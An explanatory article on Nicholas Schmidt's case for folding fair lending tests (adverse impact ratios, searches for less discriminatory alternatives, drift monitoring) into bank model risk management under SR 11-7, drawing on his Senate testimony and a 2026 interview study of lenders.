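# Nicholas Schmidt on Making Fairness Testing Part of Model Risk Management

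## Schmidt's argument and the two bodies of rules it joins

American lenders use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Bank supervisors expect lenders to practise model risk management, the policies, tests and controls that banks use to limit harm from wrong or misused models. Fair lending law, which developed separately and uses different terms, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits.

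Nicholas Schmidt, a consultant in statistics and economics, wants lenders to test for discrimination as part of model risk management. He reasons that banks already have a working system for questioning their models, that discrimination is one way a model can go wrong, and that the people who question a model should therefore check it for discrimination too. He made this argument in pieces, in papers, slides and Senate testimony between 2018 and 2024, and he often set the rules on model risk beside the rules on discrimination without saying how they relate.

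### Schmidt's work and his interest

When Schmidt testified to a Senate subcommittee in January 2024, he was a partner at BLDS, a consulting firm that applies statistics and economics to questions of law and regulation, and he led its artificial intelligence practice. Schmidt (2022), in a set of workshop slides titled *Beyond Measurement*, wrote that BLDS was fair lending adviser to lenders that issue over 70% of credit cards in the United States, and that regulators and courts also regularly engaged the firm.

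He also founded SolasAI, which makes software for measuring and reducing discrimination in models. He was its chief executive in 2022 and its chief technology officer by the time of the testimony. The Org's *Nick Schmidt*, an undated directory entry, lists him as Chief Technology and Innovation Officer. He no longer runs the company, since SolasAI (2026) named Larry Bradley as chief executive in a July press release. SolasAI sells the kind of testing that Schmidt recommends, so his report that lenders can nearly always find a fairer model if they look also describes what its product does. According to Gust's *SolasAI, Inc*, a start-up profile, BLDS uses the software heavily and serves as a sales channel for it.

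### SR 11-7

While Schmidt was making his case, the standard supervisory text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) superseded it on April 17, 2026.

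The two agencies defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, even if some of the inputs are expert opinion. They defined model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a model whose results are wrong or misused. A model can be wrong because of a mistake in its data, assumptions, mathematics or code. A bank can also misuse a sound model by applying it to a new product or by continuing to use it after the bank's customers have changed.

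The agencies' remedy covers the model's whole life. Developers should begin with a clear statement of purpose, show that their data suit the model and represent the bank's own portfolio, compare their approach with alternatives, and test the model with extreme values to find where it breaks down. The next step is model validation, which checks whether the model is sound, performs as expected and stays within its limits. The reviewers should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in its passing. They examine the design and the evidence for it, and compare the model's predictions with what later happened. If they find severe flaws, the bank should reject the model, or allow its use only under tight constraints until the flaws are fixed.

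Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, with a review at least once a year. The agencies told banks to track overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's output, because a high rate of them often means that the model needs rebuilding. They applied the same principles to models bought from vendors, and expected a bank to validate its own use of such a model even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

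A bank should document all of this. It should keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired, with each model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use and the names of the people responsible for it. The documentation should be detailed enough for someone who has never seen the model to understand how it works and what its limits are.

The Federal Reserve and OCC called their guiding principle "effective challenge," which means critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. The agencies suggested that a bank could demonstrate this standing by pointing to cases in which validation led to a change in a model or its use. How much scrutiny a model needs depends on its materiality, or how much the model matters.

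Discrimination against borrowers appears nowhere in the text, but some terms could be mistaken for references to it. "Discriminatory power" means a model's ability to rank risks well, and "data proxies" are substitute data. "Bias" comes up where the agencies discuss the objectivity of validators.

The definition of model risk does not expressly cover discrimination. It covers incorrect and misused models, but a lender can use an accurate model exactly as its builders intended and still turn down one racial group far more often than another. The harms that the agencies listed (financial loss, poor business decisions, a damaged reputation) also fall on the bank, not the applicant. A discrimination lawsuit could cause the bank some of these harms, so a bank could reasonably interpret model risk to include discrimination, but the agencies did not offer that interpretation.

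### Disparate treatment, proxies and disparate impact

The legal rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the Fair Housing Act, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Each protects certain classes, which are groups defined by a trait such as race or sex.

Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected trait or a close stand-in for it, called a proxy. Banks know to avoid the obvious case, a model with a field for the applicant's sex. Proxies cause more trouble. Schmidt, Siskin and Mansur (2018), in *How Data Scientists Help Regulators and Banks Ensure Fairness*, gave the example of a customer's "likes" on social media. Some combination of them could reveal gender almost perfectly for at least some customers. The historical example is redlining, in which lenders refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods, almost always ones with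 large minority populations, and called it a judgment about risk.

Disparate impact starts with a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected class. Schmidt and colleagues illustrated it with the FICO score, the best-known American credit score. For most products, Black and Hispanic applicants have lower scores on average than white applicants, so a model that relies on the score will offer them credit less often. The lender is probably still within the law, because the score is a valid predictor of default. The remaining question is whether another model would predict default equally well with a smaller disparity.

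Whether a variable is treated as a source of disparate treatment or disparate impact matters because disparate treatment is almost always illegal, while disparate impact may be lawful. In written answers to senators, published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2026), Schmidt used two variables to show how unclear the distinction is. Where a person shops for clothes is almost certainly a proxy for sex. The share of disposable income a person spends on clothes may also correlate with sex, but if it robustly predicts the outcome as well, a reviewer might treat it as a source of disparate impact. Schmidt complained that lenders had no clear guidance on where between these two examples a variable stops being defensible.

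Lawyers test for disparate impact with a three-step procedure that comes from employment law. The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court rejected an employer's intelligence tests and education requirement because the employer had not shown that they measured job performance. In court, the burden of proof passes back and forth. The plaintiff shows that a practice harms a protected class, the defendant shows a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that would reasonably meet that need. Schmidt and Stephens (2019), in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, kept the steps and dropped the adversaries. In their version one reviewer puts all the questions to a finished model, usually before the lender deploys it:

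1. Do protected groups get worse outcomes from the model, for instance a lower approval rate?
2. Does the model have a valid business justification?
3. Is there a fairer alternative that predicts about as well?

The slides of 2022 add a preliminary: remove any disparate treatment first, and only then start on the list.

Schmidt told the subcommittee that the doctrine applies under the Fair Housing Act and "potentially" under ECOA. He said of ECOA, "we shall see what the courts say about that".

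### Where Schmidt connects them

The 2018 paper barely connects the two bodies of rules. It cites model governance standards and anti-discrimination laws together as reasons banks find machine learning hard to adopt, then turns to the laws. Schmidt (2024) went further in his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*. He told the senators that they need not invent rules for AI from scratch, and listed four existing tools: SR 11-7, the disparate impact and disparate treatment framework, and two publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency.

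The bank supervisors had not mentioned bias, but NIST, a federal agency, had already recommended bank-style model governance as a way to reduce it. According to Schmidt, NIST's SP 1270, a publication on bias in AI, recommends the methods of model risk management, with SR 11-7 as the example, as a strong remedy for bias when an organisation combines them with newer practices such as paying outsiders to find faults. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework counts fairness among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and Schmidt judged its advice on governance to be largely in line with SR 11-7.

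Schmidt read SR 11-7 as chiefly a document about governance structures. He acknowledged its technical side, including testing and monitoring, but emphasized independent validation teams with high stature and strong financial incentives, risk executives with their own reporting lines, and documentation. This reading is slanted, though fair. Validation is the longest part of the text, and the agencies were less strict than Schmidt about independence. They accepted that separate reporting lines help, but wanted supervisors to judge independence by actions and outcomes. The slant suits his purpose because people with the authority to ask awkward questions about a model can also ask about its fairness, whereas a list of statistical tests with no fairness test on it would be little use to him.

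Schmidt thinks the question has an answer because people shape every model. He objected to what he called a fatalistic attitude, especially among technology companies, that nothing can be done about what algorithms decide. In response, he described to the senators the human choices behind a model that predicts mortgage delinquency. People choose the data, which may cover only debts and payment history or also include education and shopping habits. They choose the type of algorithm, which affects how fully anyone can explain the results. They decide that the model is accurate enough, even if it works well for applicants with strong credit and badly for the rest. They also decide which applicants to score and what to do with the scores.

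Before a model can be trained, a data scientist has to define delinquency, perhaps as 60 days without payment or as 90. A borrower with an unsteady income might fall more than two months behind and catch up before the end of the third. The lender's records would count that loan as a failure under the 60-day definition but as a success under the 90-day one. If it is counted as a failure, a model trained on those records will give lower scores to similar applicants. Schmidt argued that this one choice may determine whether people with less secure incomes, who would probably pay if given longer, get a loan at all.

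The example is a good one because neither definition is a mistake. A validator who looked only for errors would pass both, so someone also has to ask why the developer chose 60 and who is worse off as a result. The Federal Reserve and OCC came close to this point in SR 11-7 in 2011. They observed that "a considerable amount of subjective judgment" enters at various stages from development to validation, and concluded that this makes model risk management more important. Schmidt quoted NIST on the point, but SR 11-7 would have supported it at least as well.

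Schmidt drew four principles for regulators from the four frameworks. Fairness means that lenders should find and reduce discrimination in their systems. Accountability includes a right of appeal for people harmed by a decision and consequences for firms that deploy AI irresponsibly. Transparency means explaining why a system made the decision it did. Materiality means that an underwriting model should get more scrutiny than a marketing model.

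Schmidt thought SR 11-7 provided a solid foundation for judging materiality, but he broadened the concept. The agencies had tied materiality to business decisions and the bank's financial condition. Schmidt wanted the closest oversight for systems with the most potential to harm or benefit "people, society, or the environment". A small lending programme with little effect on a bank's finances could therefore rank much higher on his scale than on the agencies'.

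At the hearing, Senator Cynthia Lummis asked which of the four principles most needed improvement. Schmidt said that fairness kept him up at night. To address it, he proposed extending model governance standards like those of the Federal Reserve and the OCC to smaller lenders and to industries such as health care. In a written answer in the Senate Banking Committee record, he partly credited those standards for the lending industry's resilience since the housing crisis of 2008 and 2009. He offered no measurement to support this, and much else in bank regulation changed after the crisis.

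The two bodies of rules connect most directly at the second step of the legal test, business justification. Schmidt and Stephens observed that model governance in banks is generally robust, so by the time a fairness reviewer arrives, the bank has already established that the model predicts default acceptably well, and the business justification is nearly always there. But they added that the reviewer must still check whether each variable is reasonable. Schmidt repeated the point to the senators in 2024, saying that a well-built underwriting model that uses traditional credit bureau data and has passed rigorous governance "would almost certainly pass this hurdle".

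That answers one of the three questions, the one whose answer favours the lender. A validator could comply fully with SR 11-7 without comparing approval rates by race or looking for a version of the model that narrows the gap. In another written answer, Schmidt called for standards that mandate "testing and validation of the fairness of models", which would require validators to do both.

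## How fairness tests fit into each stage of a model's life

A bank that wants to test for discrimination within model risk management has to add something at nearly every stage. In the 2022 workshop slides, Schmidt listed six steps:

1. Limit the data available for modelling.
2. Review the data and the model's use for legal, ethical and reputational risk.
3. Keep protected-class data out, unless using it is justified and legal.
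4. Test the model for disparate impact and, if necessary, for proxies.
5. Search for less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs), models that do the job about as well with a smaller disparity.
6. Monitor for drift, especially in how the lender uses the model.

The list has no entry for rating a model's materiality, justifying the model or documenting the work, but Schmidt covered all three elsewhere. His technical papers date from 2018 to 2021, so they need checking against later practice. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test their models, but nobody at the smaller lenders.

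### Rating the model

A lender starts by deciding how much testing a model needs. At the Senate hearing, Schmidt drew a starker contrast than the one between marketing and underwriting models. He compared an Excel spreadsheet with an underwriting algorithm that scores millions of people.

Some lenders already work this way. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that its policy rates each model by what it does and how the lender uses it, and matches the testing to the rating. A vendor offered the rule of thumb that "the closer the model is to the consumer, the higher the fair lending risk". At another lender, models in the top risk category get a full disparate impact analysis.

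An approval-rate test at the underwriting stage covers only the people who applied, so the underwriting model can pass even if a marketing model steers offers away from a protected class and few of its members apply. In a slide on what he called model systems, Schmidt traced a loan back through the credit model, the applications and the marketing to the lender's choice of markets and locations. A low rating can justify a lighter test of the marketing model, but skipping the test could leave such steering undetected. The lender should record which decision the model affects, how many people it reaches and why it got its rating.

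### Reviewing the data and variables

Compliance teams traditionally review a model's variables one at a time. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues wrote that these teams flag suspicious variables and check how closely each correlates with a protected trait. The teams reject a variable if the correlation looks too high or if its only clear connection with the outcome is through that trait. Schmidt and colleagues conceded that this involved some "we'll know it when we see it" judgment. Later practice seems a little more formal. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep colour-coded lists of variables, with red ones banned, yellow ones marked for further analysis and green ones accepted as having a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

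A validator who looks only at predictive power could approve a variable that deserves a yellow mark. Schmidt and Stephens discussed research on a German e-commerce company, whose customers were 30% less likely to default if their email addresses contained their names. They guessed that the variable might indicate who has a job, because work addresses usually contain a name. If so, a model that uses it penalises employed people who apply from a personal address without their name in it. Applicants could also game the variable by opening a new email account.

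A known weakness of reviewing variables one at a time is that several innocent-looking ones can combine into a proxy. This is presumably why Schmidt's fourth step checks for proxies again after the model is built. In written answers to Senator Raphael Warnock, Schmidt also warned that gaps in newer kinds of credit data often differ by race. Under SR 11-7, developers were already supposed to show that their data represented the bank's portfolio, and running the same check separately for each group would add little work.

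The third step, keeping protected-class data out, applies to the model, not the test. Reviewers need applicants' race and sex, or estimates of them, to compare outcomes. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally have no self-reported race data, so according to Black and colleagues they estimate race from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Errors in those estimates affect every figure calculated from them, and the lender should record which method it used.

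### Measuring the disparity

For a yes-or-no decision, Schmidt and colleagues used the adverse impact ratio:

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{\% of protected class with the favourable outcome}}{\text{\% of comparison class with the favourable outcome}}$$

A value of 1 means equal rates. For a continuous result, such as a score or an interest rate, they used the standardized mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{100 \times (\bar{x}_{pc} - \bar{x}_{cc})}{\sigma}$$

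Here $\bar{x}_{pc}$ and $\bar{x}_{cc}$ are the average outcomes of the protected and comparison classes, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the whole population. In an invented example, the protected class has a mean credit score of 640, the comparison class has a mean of 665, and the standard deviation is 80. The SMD is 100 × (640 − 665) / 80, or about −31.

Schmidt and colleagues suggested thresholds of 0.80 or 0.90 for the AIR and −30 for the SMD, so this invented model, with an SMD of −31, narrowly fails. They offered these thresholds as their own practice because regulators had not specified any. The 0.80 threshold matches the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines from 1978. Practitioners still had no official threshold when Black and colleagues interviewed them, and lenders used different ones.

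The thresholds measure practical significance, meaning whether a gap is large enough to matter. A lender also needs to check statistical significance, meaning whether the gap could easily have arisen by chance. Suppose a large lender approves 59% of 100,000 protected-class applicants and 60% of 100,000 others. Chance would almost never produce that gap, but the AIR is 0.98 and few people would call it discrimination. Now suppose a small lender approves 18 of 40 protected-class applicants and 24 of 40 others. The AIR is 0.75, below both thresholds, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance.

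Reviewers can misread the SMD because its sign and scale vary. The sign depends on whether a high value is good or bad for the customer, so a protected class that pays higher interest rates has a positive SMD. The scale differs between papers. In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow*, which Schmidt co-wrote, Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) tested two models that predict which mortgages will be high-priced, and left out the multiplication by 100. They reported an SMD of about 0.62 between Black and white borrowers for each model, which is 62 on the 2018 scale and double the suggested limit. Both models failed for race, with AIRs of 0.78 and 0.74, but passed for sex, with AIRs of about 0.95 for women compared with men.

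The AIR also depends on the lender's cutoff for approving loans. Data scientists often classify cases at a predicted probability of 50%. Schmidt warned against measuring disparities at that cutoff unless the lender actually lends to people with a 50% chance of default.

The invented scores above show how much the cutoff can change the AIR for the same model. The example assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve, that a score of 500 corresponds to a 50% chance of default, and that the lender actually approves people at 720 or above. At a cutoff of 500, 96.0% of the protected class and 98.0% of the comparison class would pass, for an AIR of 0.98. At 720, the rates are 15.9% and 24.6%, for an AIR of 0.65.

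The score does not always determine the lender's decision. In one example from FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a nonprofit's account of practice at large banks, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and reviews the rest further. Testing only the score would miss any disparity that arises in that middle band, so the reviewer should also calculate the AIR on final decisions.

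Academic researchers have proposed many other measures, often comparing error rates between groups. In *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021), including Schmidt, advised lenders to be careful with these measures. Courts and regulators had generally looked at differences in favourable outcomes, and a lender that chose its model by error rates alone could make those differences worse.

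### Justifying the model

If the test finds a material disparity, the lender has to show a business reason for the model. Schmidt thought rigorous governance of a model that uses traditional credit bureau data would nearly always provide one. In Schmidt's slides, the standard is whether a model is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a phrase from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Validators check much the same thing, so a fairness reviewer can use their report as evidence.

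The claim is sound, but accurate predictions for every group do not rule out a low AIR. Suppose that among applicants whom a model gives a 20% chance of default, 20% of the men and 20% of the women do default, and that the model is just as accurate at every other level of risk. A validator would be pleased with that model, but if a larger share of the women are in the risky bands, the lender will still approve a smaller share of them. Schmidt and Stephens described a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that several attractive definitions of fairness, including this kind of accuracy within groups, almost always conflict when groups default at different rates.

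They also do not rule out a fairer model, because a validator who tests one model learns nothing about the others. The governance process can help here in a way Schmidt did not mention. Under SR 11-7, developers were supposed to compare their approach with alternatives, so a bank may already have several rejected models on file. It will have compared them on accuracy and stability. Calculating an AIR for each would be an easy way to start looking for a fairer one.

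Some lenders stop once they have justified a model. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that their institution compares a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate, and treats the model as low risk if it does not widen the existing gap. Another lawyer's firm often skips statistical testing if a model uses ordinary credit data, partly because the firm is not sure what it would change. Schmidt concluded from his reasoning about bureau data that when a model is easy to justify, the reviewer can move on to the search, although the same reasoning could be used to defend skipping the tests.

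### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

With older statistical models, analysts looked for an LDA by adding or dropping a few variables and testing again. Schmidt told Warnock that this sometimes worked but often changed little.

Machine learning makes the search harder. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that 30 variables give over a billion possible specifications. Each variable is either in or out, so there are 2^30 combinations. A computer that built and tested one model a second would need 34 years to get through them.

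The count is just as large for an ordinary regression with 30 variables. But in a regression, an analyst can easily calculate how much each variable adds to the disparity and start with those that add the most. In a machine learning model, the variables interact, so a variable that is harmless in one combination may sharply increase disparity in another, and the analyst has to test combinations. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the only feasible method was to have AI search for a fairer model.

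The same complexity makes the search more fruitful, because there is more to adjust. Schmidt and Stephens described three techniques beyond changing the variables:

- **Hyperparameters** are the settings that control how an algorithm learns. Changing them within a sensible range shifts the predictions slightly, and in many cases reduces the disparity.
- **Regularization**, as they used the term, makes the algorithm weigh each gain in accuracy against any increase in disparity while it learns. In their illustration, splitting applicants at a credit score of 600 classifies 75% of them correctly with an AIR of 0.65. Splitting at 700 gets 73% right and raises the AIR to 0.79. They thought the trade probably worthwhile, although 0.79 still falls short of the laxer threshold.
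- **Adversarial de-biasing** trains a second model to guess each customer's race, sex or age from the first model's predictions, and adjusts the first model until the guesses get worse.

Two years later, Hall, Schmidt and their colleagues were more cautious. They thought that methods that explicitly use protected-class status in training, as adversarial de-biasing does, were unlikely to be acceptable under ECOA, even if the lender's purpose was to make its decisions fairer. They considered searches over variables and hyperparameters safer, since the lender can build every candidate model without protected-class data and measure the disparities afterwards.

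They also described using explanation tools to guide the search. These tools estimate how much each variable contributes to the predictions and to the disparity. The analyst can then drop variables that add much disparity and little accuracy, and bring in ones that add much accuracy and little disparity. In an example on a realistic lending model, an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far, produced several models that matched the original's performance with less disparate impact.

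Practice has changed more slowly than these papers might suggest. Most of the people who discussed their methods with Black and colleagues still relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one variable at a time and retrains the model. Schmidt called this technique traditional in 2019, and most participants believed that complex models needed something better. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. One engineer's firm had used adversarial methods and found them far more effective than drop-one, but many other participants thought the legal risk was too high.

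### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A lender has a validated underwriting model, and its analysts have found one promising alternative. They measure both at the lender's real approval cutoff. AUC measures how well a model ranks applicants by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Protected class approved | 45% | 49% |
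| Comparison class approved | 60% | 58% |
| AIR | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.777 |

The current model fails both AIR thresholds, 0.80 and 0.90. The alternative meets only the lower one, so the lender needs to have chosen its threshold before seeing the results. Compared with the current model, the alternative approves 400 more of every 10,000 protected-class applicants and 200 fewer of every 10,000 comparison-class applicants.

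AUC falls by 0.003. Schmidt warned modellers against assuming that a gain of even 0.001 means anything, but that doesn't prove 0.003 is trivial. The analysts should check whether the gap between the two models persists across several samples of data, then estimate its cost in loan losses. For comparison, when Gill and colleagues tested an ordinary neural network and a more explainable kind on the mortgage data, the AUCs were 0.871 and 0.868. Lenders disagree about how large a drop in AUC they should accept.

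### Documenting the work

Someone who took no part in the comparison should be able to reconstruct it from the validation file. For the invented lender, that means recording:

- the cutoff and any other approval rules that the analysts applied;
- the number of applicants in each group, and how the lender determined or estimated their race and sex;
- the approval rates and AIRs for both models, the tests of statistical significance and the threshold;
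- both AUCs, measured on the same data, with the range across samples and the estimated effect on losses;
- how the analysts searched, how many candidates they built and what they changed to get this one;
- which model the lender chose, who decided and why.

A bank can use its existing process for much of this work. Schmidt and Stephens noted that lenders can automate the tools that trace bias to particular variables and put the results into their standard model documentation.

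Many lenders already write something similar. A vendor described to Black and colleagues a business justification memo that covers the model, its variables and performance, the test results, any viable LDAs and the reasons for adopting or rejecting them. Lenders often prepare this memo for regulators after finding a disparate impact, so a model that the lender never tested may have no memo. A long memo can also make a cursory search for LDAs look thorough. One engineer said that many institutions mainly want "a credible performance" of looking for an LDA. Including the number of candidates and the results for each would make a cursory search harder to pass off as a real one.

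### Monitoring for drift

Banks already monitor deployed models for changes in the applicant population, the economy and the model's behaviour, according to FinRegLab's summary. Any of these changes can alter the AIR as well as the model's accuracy. FinRegLab's framework does not discuss fair lending in depth because federal regulators were amending the requirements, so a bank that wants a fairness check at this stage has to add its own. It could recalculate the AIR on real decisions at each periodic review, including decisions where staff overrode the model.

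Schmidt singled out usage drift, in which the lender starts using an unchanged model differently. The simplest case is raising the cutoff. With the invented bell curves above, the AIR looks harmless at a low cutoff but alarming at a high one.

A lender might also start using a score that it tested for approvals to set credit limits. In an illustration from FinRegLab, a high-scoring customer gets a $10,000 card limit and a low-scoring one gets $1,000. The earlier AIR covers only who gets a card. The size of the limit is a continuous outcome and needs an SMD, which nobody will have calculated. Performance monitoring may not reveal the change, because the score can still predict default as well as before. Someone has to compare the purpose listed in the model inventory with how the lender's staff now use the score, and send the model back for testing if the two differ.

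## Who tests, who challenges and who decides

Each of these tests needs someone to run it and someone with authority to act on the result. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Lummis asked how to improve areas where people used data in an unsophisticated way. Schmidt replied that "these are mostly people problems".

### Schmidt's sceptics

Schmidt told Lummis that data scientists are "drunk on algorithms". He said they get excited about the mathematics and the next new thing, and don't step back to ask what they are doing. He wanted to make them explain what they are putting into the model, why, and what purpose it serves. He thought the way to get those answers was to require effective model governance.

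He also wanted lawyers and compliance staff "in the middle of the room". He tells his clients that lawyers are the best data scientists because they are the most sceptical and negative people present. The remark was partly meant to please an audience of lawyers, but he seems to hire on a similar principle. He told Senator Mike Rounds that he likes to hire English and history majors and teach them statistics, because they are the thoughtful ones.

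In his written answers, Schmidt gave an example of how this scepticism might work. A modeller wants to use a needlessly complex algorithm to assess credit. If the company knows it will have to explain the algorithm's decisions, its business and compliance leaders may refuse to let the modeller use it. Schmidt thought this would be a good result, because overly complex algorithms are often unfair and unsafe. In this example the business leaders side with compliance, which they do not always do.

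In his 2022 slides, Schmidt listed common pitfalls in fairness work, including taking compliance advice from people with no compliance or business experience, and running "the cool new de-biasing algorithm" without asking what it accomplishes and whether it is legal. He praised the research on fairness in AI but warned against ignoring the regulations that lenders work under.

Lawyers have the opposite weakness, since they can ask why a variable is in the model but may be unable to tell whether the answer is any good. Hall and colleagues, who included Schmidt, counted validators, auditors and legal and compliance staff among the less technical audiences who need to understand a model. They expected closer collaboration between legal, compliance, audit, risk and data science staff to become more important. The independent validators whom Schmidt values could help lawyers assess the answers,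 since they understand the mathematics.

### The 2026 interview study

Black and colleagues offer a way to check this picture against practice. They approached more than 100 people, many through their professional networks, and interviewed 35. By main role, these were 11 engineers, ten vendors and other third parties, seven lawyers and seven regulators. The interviews lasted up to an hour and covered how organisations test their models, how teams work together and who decides what to launch. The researchers looked for themes and did not try to measure how common each practice was, so readers cannot infer a share of lenders from the phrase "many participants".

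The study has other limits besides leaving out smaller institutions. The researchers spoke to no state regulators. Participants may have made their employers sound better than they were, and the interviewers told them not to disclose privileged legal advice. The interviews came before recent changes in federal policy, so they describe how lenders worked under the earlier rules.

Some of the findings support Schmidt. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at institutions covered by fair lending law described a designated fair lending team. These lenders had formal testing procedures, and many rated a model's risk before deciding how thoroughly to test it. In Elicitation's newsletter article *(Un)supervised*, one of the study's co-authors added that the teams had set channels for reporting to decision-makers and that their incentives were not directly tied to a model's release. This is close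 to the independence Schmidt wants. However, the researchers sought people with experience of testing for discrimination, so they were unlikely to hear from lenders that did none.

The study also includes a lawyer of the kind Schmidt had in mind, who described asking colleagues whether they would really want their grandmother to know what the company was doing. Some modellers fit Schmidt's description too. A vendor had heard them argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

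But other participants described the reverse. A lawyer pointed out that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk, which is an argument against testing. An engineer who wanted to improve the testing methods found the fair lending team defensive. The team maintained that the firm was already doing everything the law required, which made it hard to admit that anything needed improving. Another engineer wanted data scientists to consider fairness while they built models, but struggled even to get the compliance side to talk, and eventually left the company partly for this reason.

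In these cases the data scientists asked the awkward questions and the compliance staff resisted them. Involving lawyers helps if their job is to question the model, but lawyers who are there to defend the company may be just as sceptical about testing the model.

### Who can turn down a fairer model

At the lenders Black and colleagues studied, the business side usually made the decision, with advice from the fair lending team. One engineer said company policy let an executive decide that a less discriminatory model was not worth its cost, launch the original and accept the legal risk. Several other participants described the same arrangement. A lawyer at another firm did not think lenders were expected to make unprofitable decisions.

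A fair lending team that an executive can overrule may lack the standing needed for effective challenge. Model validators had firmer support under SR 11-7, which instructed banks to reject or restrict models with severe flaws. One way to assess a fair lending team's standing is to count how often its work changes a model. Black and colleagues planned to ask engineers how many times they had seen a fairer model replace the original, but published no figure.

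One reason to let executives decide is that they answer for the losses. Another is that the choice sometimes involves trade-offs between protected groups. Two engineers said it was difficult to reduce disparities for every group at once. A model that narrows the gap for Black applicants might widen it for older ones, and a statistical test can't determine which matters more. But the business side often also decided what counted as a viable alternative. An executive who can define "viable" after seeing the candidate models can reject any fairer one.

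### How much accuracy to give up

Two groups of reviewers often disagree about viability, a question one vendor called "the source of half of my misery in life". According to an engineer in the study, model risk staff focus on the model's performance and may want to lose as little of it as possible, while fair lending staff will accept a small loss for a meaningful reduction in disparity, so the two groups have to "hash it out".

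This complicates Schmidt's proposal, because the model risk staff are often the ones resisting. Making them responsible for fairness would give them both goals but no guidance on how to trade one off against the other.

Many firms would accept almost no loss of performance to make a model fairer. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies accepted no loss at all. A vendor described modellers who would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic when their baseline model scored 0.50. The statistic measures how well a model separates people who default from people who don't.

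The same vendor thought this was inconsistent. Models lose accuracy as conditions change, and lenders let it fall by perhaps 2.5% or 5% before retraining them. The vendor asked why a loss of that size should matter when the purpose is to reduce a disparate impact if it doesn't matter for the bank's safety.

The worked example shows how far apart the two standards can be. Its invented lender would let the current model's AUC fall by 2.5%, from 0.780 to 0.7605, before retraining. The fairer alternative lowers the AUC by 0.003, less than a sixth of that 0.0195 allowance. A stricter lender might apply the 2.5% only to the 0.280 above chance, which would allow a loss of 0.007, and the alternative would still pass.

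Modellers can reasonably reply that nobody chooses drift. A lender tolerates it because retraining takes time and money, and expects to recover the lost accuracy afterwards. A fairer model starts with lower accuracy and then drifts too. If the current model would take 12 months to fall to 0.7605, an alternative that starts at 0.777 and declines at the same rate would get there in a little over ten. The lender would have to retrain sooner, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of raising the AIR from 0.75 to 0.84.

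They can also quote Schmidt, who wrote in his slides that organisations compete in an environment "where small drops in model accuracy may lead to large relative losses". He did not explain how, but a lender's rival with a better model could identify the safest borrowers and offer them lower rates, leaving the lender with riskier customers.

His remark about competition is compatible with his warning not to trust a gain of 0.001 in AUC, because a small difference on test data may not reflect a real difference in accuracy. *Machine Learning* (2020), a white paper by BLDS, Discover Financial Services and the software company H2O.ai, explains that data scientists can often find many models that predict almost equally well. Nobody can be sure which of them will predict best in use, so the lender can choose the fairest. A modeller who rejects an alternative over a loss of 0.003 should be able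 to show that the loss is real and how much it would cost.

Schmidt's own answer was the Pareto frontier, the set of models whose disparity cannot be reduced further without losing accuracy. He advised organisations to do the best they can. A lender following this approach would reject any model that it could make fairer without losing accuracy, but it would still have to choose among the models on the frontier. A fixed limit on accuracy loss might not lead to the choice Schmidt would make. In their credit-score illustration, Schmidt and Stephens favoured a trade-off that reduced the model's accuracy by about 2.7%, which a lender with a 2.5% limit would have rejected.

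To measure the loss, some lenders in the study used AUC, some the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, some accuracy, and others a forecast of dollars lost. Dollars are the most useful to an executive, who has to compare the cost with the legal risk and the benefit to applicants. A lender could set its limit in dollars before the search begins and put it in the same policy as its retraining allowance. Anyone could then see whether the lender treats the two kinds of loss differently and ask why.

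### Separating the builders from the testers

In banks, the "first line" is the staff who build and use models, and the "second line" is the separate risk and compliance staff who check them. Many participants told Black and colleagues that only the second line could see protected-class data. One engineer explained that nobody wanted race or ethnicity to end up in a model.

Some lenders hid the test results as well. If a model did badly, the second line told the modellers to change it but did not show them the analysis. They then had to guess what to fix, send the model back and wait for another verdict.

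Keeping the teams apart helps make testing independent, since people who want to launch a model are poorly placed to judge it. SR 11-7 made the same point about validation. Separation also reduces the risk of disparate treatment, because a modeller who knows applicants' race could build a model that uses it, even with good intentions.

Test results can create this risk without revealing anyone's race. One lender gave its modellers an automatic tool that estimated a model's bias during development, but limited how many times they could run it. A lawyer there explained that a modeller who ran it 150 times could indirectly get at the demographic information. Each result shows whether the latest change widened or narrowed the gap between groups, so after enough runs the modeller could use race to guide changes to the model without seeing the demographic data.

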